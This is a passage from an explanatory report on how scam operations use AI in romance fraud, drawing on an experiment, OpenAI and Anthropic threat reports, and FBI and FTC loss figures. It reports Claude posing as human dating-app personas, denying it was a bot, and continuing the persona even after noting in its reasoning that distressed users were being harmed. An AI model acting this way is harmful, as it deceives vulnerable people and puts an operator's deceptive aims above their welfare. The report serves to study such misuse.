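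The human partners were beginners from the first author's university with six hours of training, whereas a scam worker may have months of practice and a quota to meet. Gressel and colleagues accept that real scammers would probably do better. The participants came largely from the same university and its networks. The researchers think such people are harder to fool than typical victims, which would make the result more worrying. But the participants had also agreed to talk to both partners every day, while a real target can stop replying after the first message. Installing a free app also puts no money at risk, so the 46% is not an estimate of how many people would hand over their savings.

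Participants sent 70% to 80% of all their messages to the AI. They may have done so because they liked it more, or they may have come to like it because it kept the conversation going. If keeping the conversation going made them like it, the AI's advantage comes partly from sustained messaging, which a Telegram bot that drafts single replies does not provide.

For the Telegram bot, the experiment's most important limit is that it compared an AI working alone with a person working alone, while the bot's customers were people with AI help. A closer test would compare scammers who had the bot with scammers who had only their scripts. The experiment also wasn't designed to test translation, scammers' most common use of AI. It does support the bot's sales pitch, because text from a Claude model made people feel listened to even when the "friend" was following a scammer's agenda.

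### From drafting replies to holding the conversation

Early cases were closer to the Telegram bot than to the experiment. The Cambodian network that OpenAI described in February 2025 mostly used ChatGPT for translation, but sometimes asked it to reply as a flirty young woman. Fluent text did not always work. Some targets called out the scam or told the scammers to leave them alone, and some of the network's social media posts got no response. Other conversations mentioned transfers of thousands of dollars, though OpenAI could not see whether anyone had paid.

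A year later, OpenAI found a network that had automated part of its conversations with targets. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) calls the case "Date Bait". Scammers probably based in Cambodia advertised a fake dating agency to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to Telegram, where they received both automated replies and messages from human operators using ChatGPT. A "mentor" then took over and used ChatGPT to pressure the men into paying for a series of increasingly expensive "missions". The scammers' messages suggested that they handled hundreds of targets at a time and made thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify these figures.

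OpenAI's investigators thought the scheme's targeted advertisements, rather than AI, had been a key driver of its reach. They concluded more generally that AI-generated content did not appear to be decisive by itself.

In the Poipet network that OpenAI reported in July 2026, people still worked the older way, using ChatGPT to invent personas and translate chats. They also used it to manage the workplace, including records of workers' debts, salary deductions and fines.

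Anthropic's September 2026 report describes the biggest change. A China-based app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas talking with at least 25,000 people. Users in the US saw a feed where about three in four profiles were AI. They had a limited number of messages and matches, and bought more with in-app coins.

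Claude handled roughly 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, or about 170,000 a day. As a rough comparison, a person sending one message a minute for 12 hours would send 720 a day, so matching the apps' pace would take more than 230 people. That is close to the 260 message writers in the Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues mapped. The studio still recruited gig workers for video calls and social media follows, to convince users that the apps were genuine. Their chat was also partly automated, with a smaller model from another company offering three possible replies for the worker to choose from.

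Unlike the Telegram bot, the dating apps sent Claude's words straight to victims, so victims could ask the model whether it was a bot. The studio had instructed the personas never to admit to being automated, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app and did not mention the deception or the payments. In a few cases, including some where users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but still replied as the persona.

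The way the dating apps made money may explain why they could automate so much. The studio earned a few coins at a time from the conversation itself, so one clumsy reply lost it little money. In romance baiting, a mistake after weeks of work can lose a target worth a hundred thousand dollars, which is why companies save their best people for the final stage. The apps therefore show that a model can hold thousands of affectionate conversations at once for profit, but not that it can talk someone into a fake investment. Anthropic gave no figure for what users spent, and it chose its cases because they were notable, so they are weak evidence about the typical scammer in 2026.

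### What the loss figures can show

Reported losses have grown along with the use of AI. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives the latest full-year figures from the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, where most complaints come from Americans:

| Type of fraud | Losses in 2023 | Losses in 2024 | Losses in 2025 | Part of 2025 losses where the complaint mentions AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
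| Confidence and romance | $653 million | $672 million | $929 million | $19 million |
| Investment | $4.57 billion | $6.57 billion | $8.65 billion | $632 million |

Neither row measures romance baiting. The FBI gives every complaint a single type, so a fake romance that ended in a fake investment may appear in either row. The first row also includes "grandparent" scams, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble, and the second includes investment frauds that involve no romance. The closest match is probably cryptocurrency investment fraud, which the FBI attributes largely to criminal groups in Southeast Asia and which caused $7.2 billion in losses in 2025.

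The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), the US consumer protection agency, reported that romance-scam losses rose 22% in 2025, compared with 38% in the FBI's data. The FTC collects its own reports but also receives reports from other government bodies, so adding its totals to the FBI's could count some victims twice.

The last column of the table covers only complaints that refer to AI, which account for 2% of romance losses and 7% of investment losses. These figures could understate AI's role, because someone who received a compliment written by Claude and sent by a human scammer would have no reason to mention AI, and the FBI suggests that many victims don't realise AI was involved. They could also overstate it, because a victim who put money into a fake "AI trading" scheme might mention AI even if a person wrote every message.

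The timing of the losses doesn't settle the question either. The insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed said language models became their main writing tool in 2024, yet romance losses rose only 3% that year, then 38% in 2025. That could be a delayed effect, since these scams take months and victims may take even longer to report them. But investment losses grew faster in 2024 than in 2025.

Most of the 2025 growth in reported losses came from a rise in complaints. Romance complaints rose by 29%, while the average loss per complaint rose by about 7%, to roughly $40,000. Investment complaints rose by 52%, while the average loss fell. More persuasive messages could explain the rise in complaints, but so could more scammers, more advertising or more victims willing to come forward.

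Some of those other causes are visible in the data. The FTC found that people of almost every age lost more to scams that began on social media than to scams that began any other way, and that Facebook alone accounted for far more losses than text messages or email. An FTC official linked the jump in losses from all kinds of fraud to a sharp rise in reports of losses of $100,000 or more, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. The official also noted that reported losses are only a fraction of actual losses, so a change in how many victims report can look like a change in the crime.

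People also use AI to protect themselves from scams. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others used it to commit them. That ratio counts only the scam use OpenAI can recognise. It also doesn't measure financial harm, since one scammer's prompt may help to take someone's savings, while many of the checks concern an obviously fake text.

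Loss statistics can't isolate AI's contribution because they don't show what the same scam companies would have earned without it. Records from inside a company might show this if some teams had adopted AI before others, but no one has published such a comparison. AI could also raise a company's profits without increasing victims' losses, by letting fewer workers hold the same number of conversations.

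Romance fraud also harms the workers who are trafficked to carry it out. C4ADS argues that translation tools let scam companies recruit workers regardless of the languages they speak. If so, the lower barrier that Anthropic described also gives traffickers more people to target, because they no longer need to find someone who can write to Americans in English.
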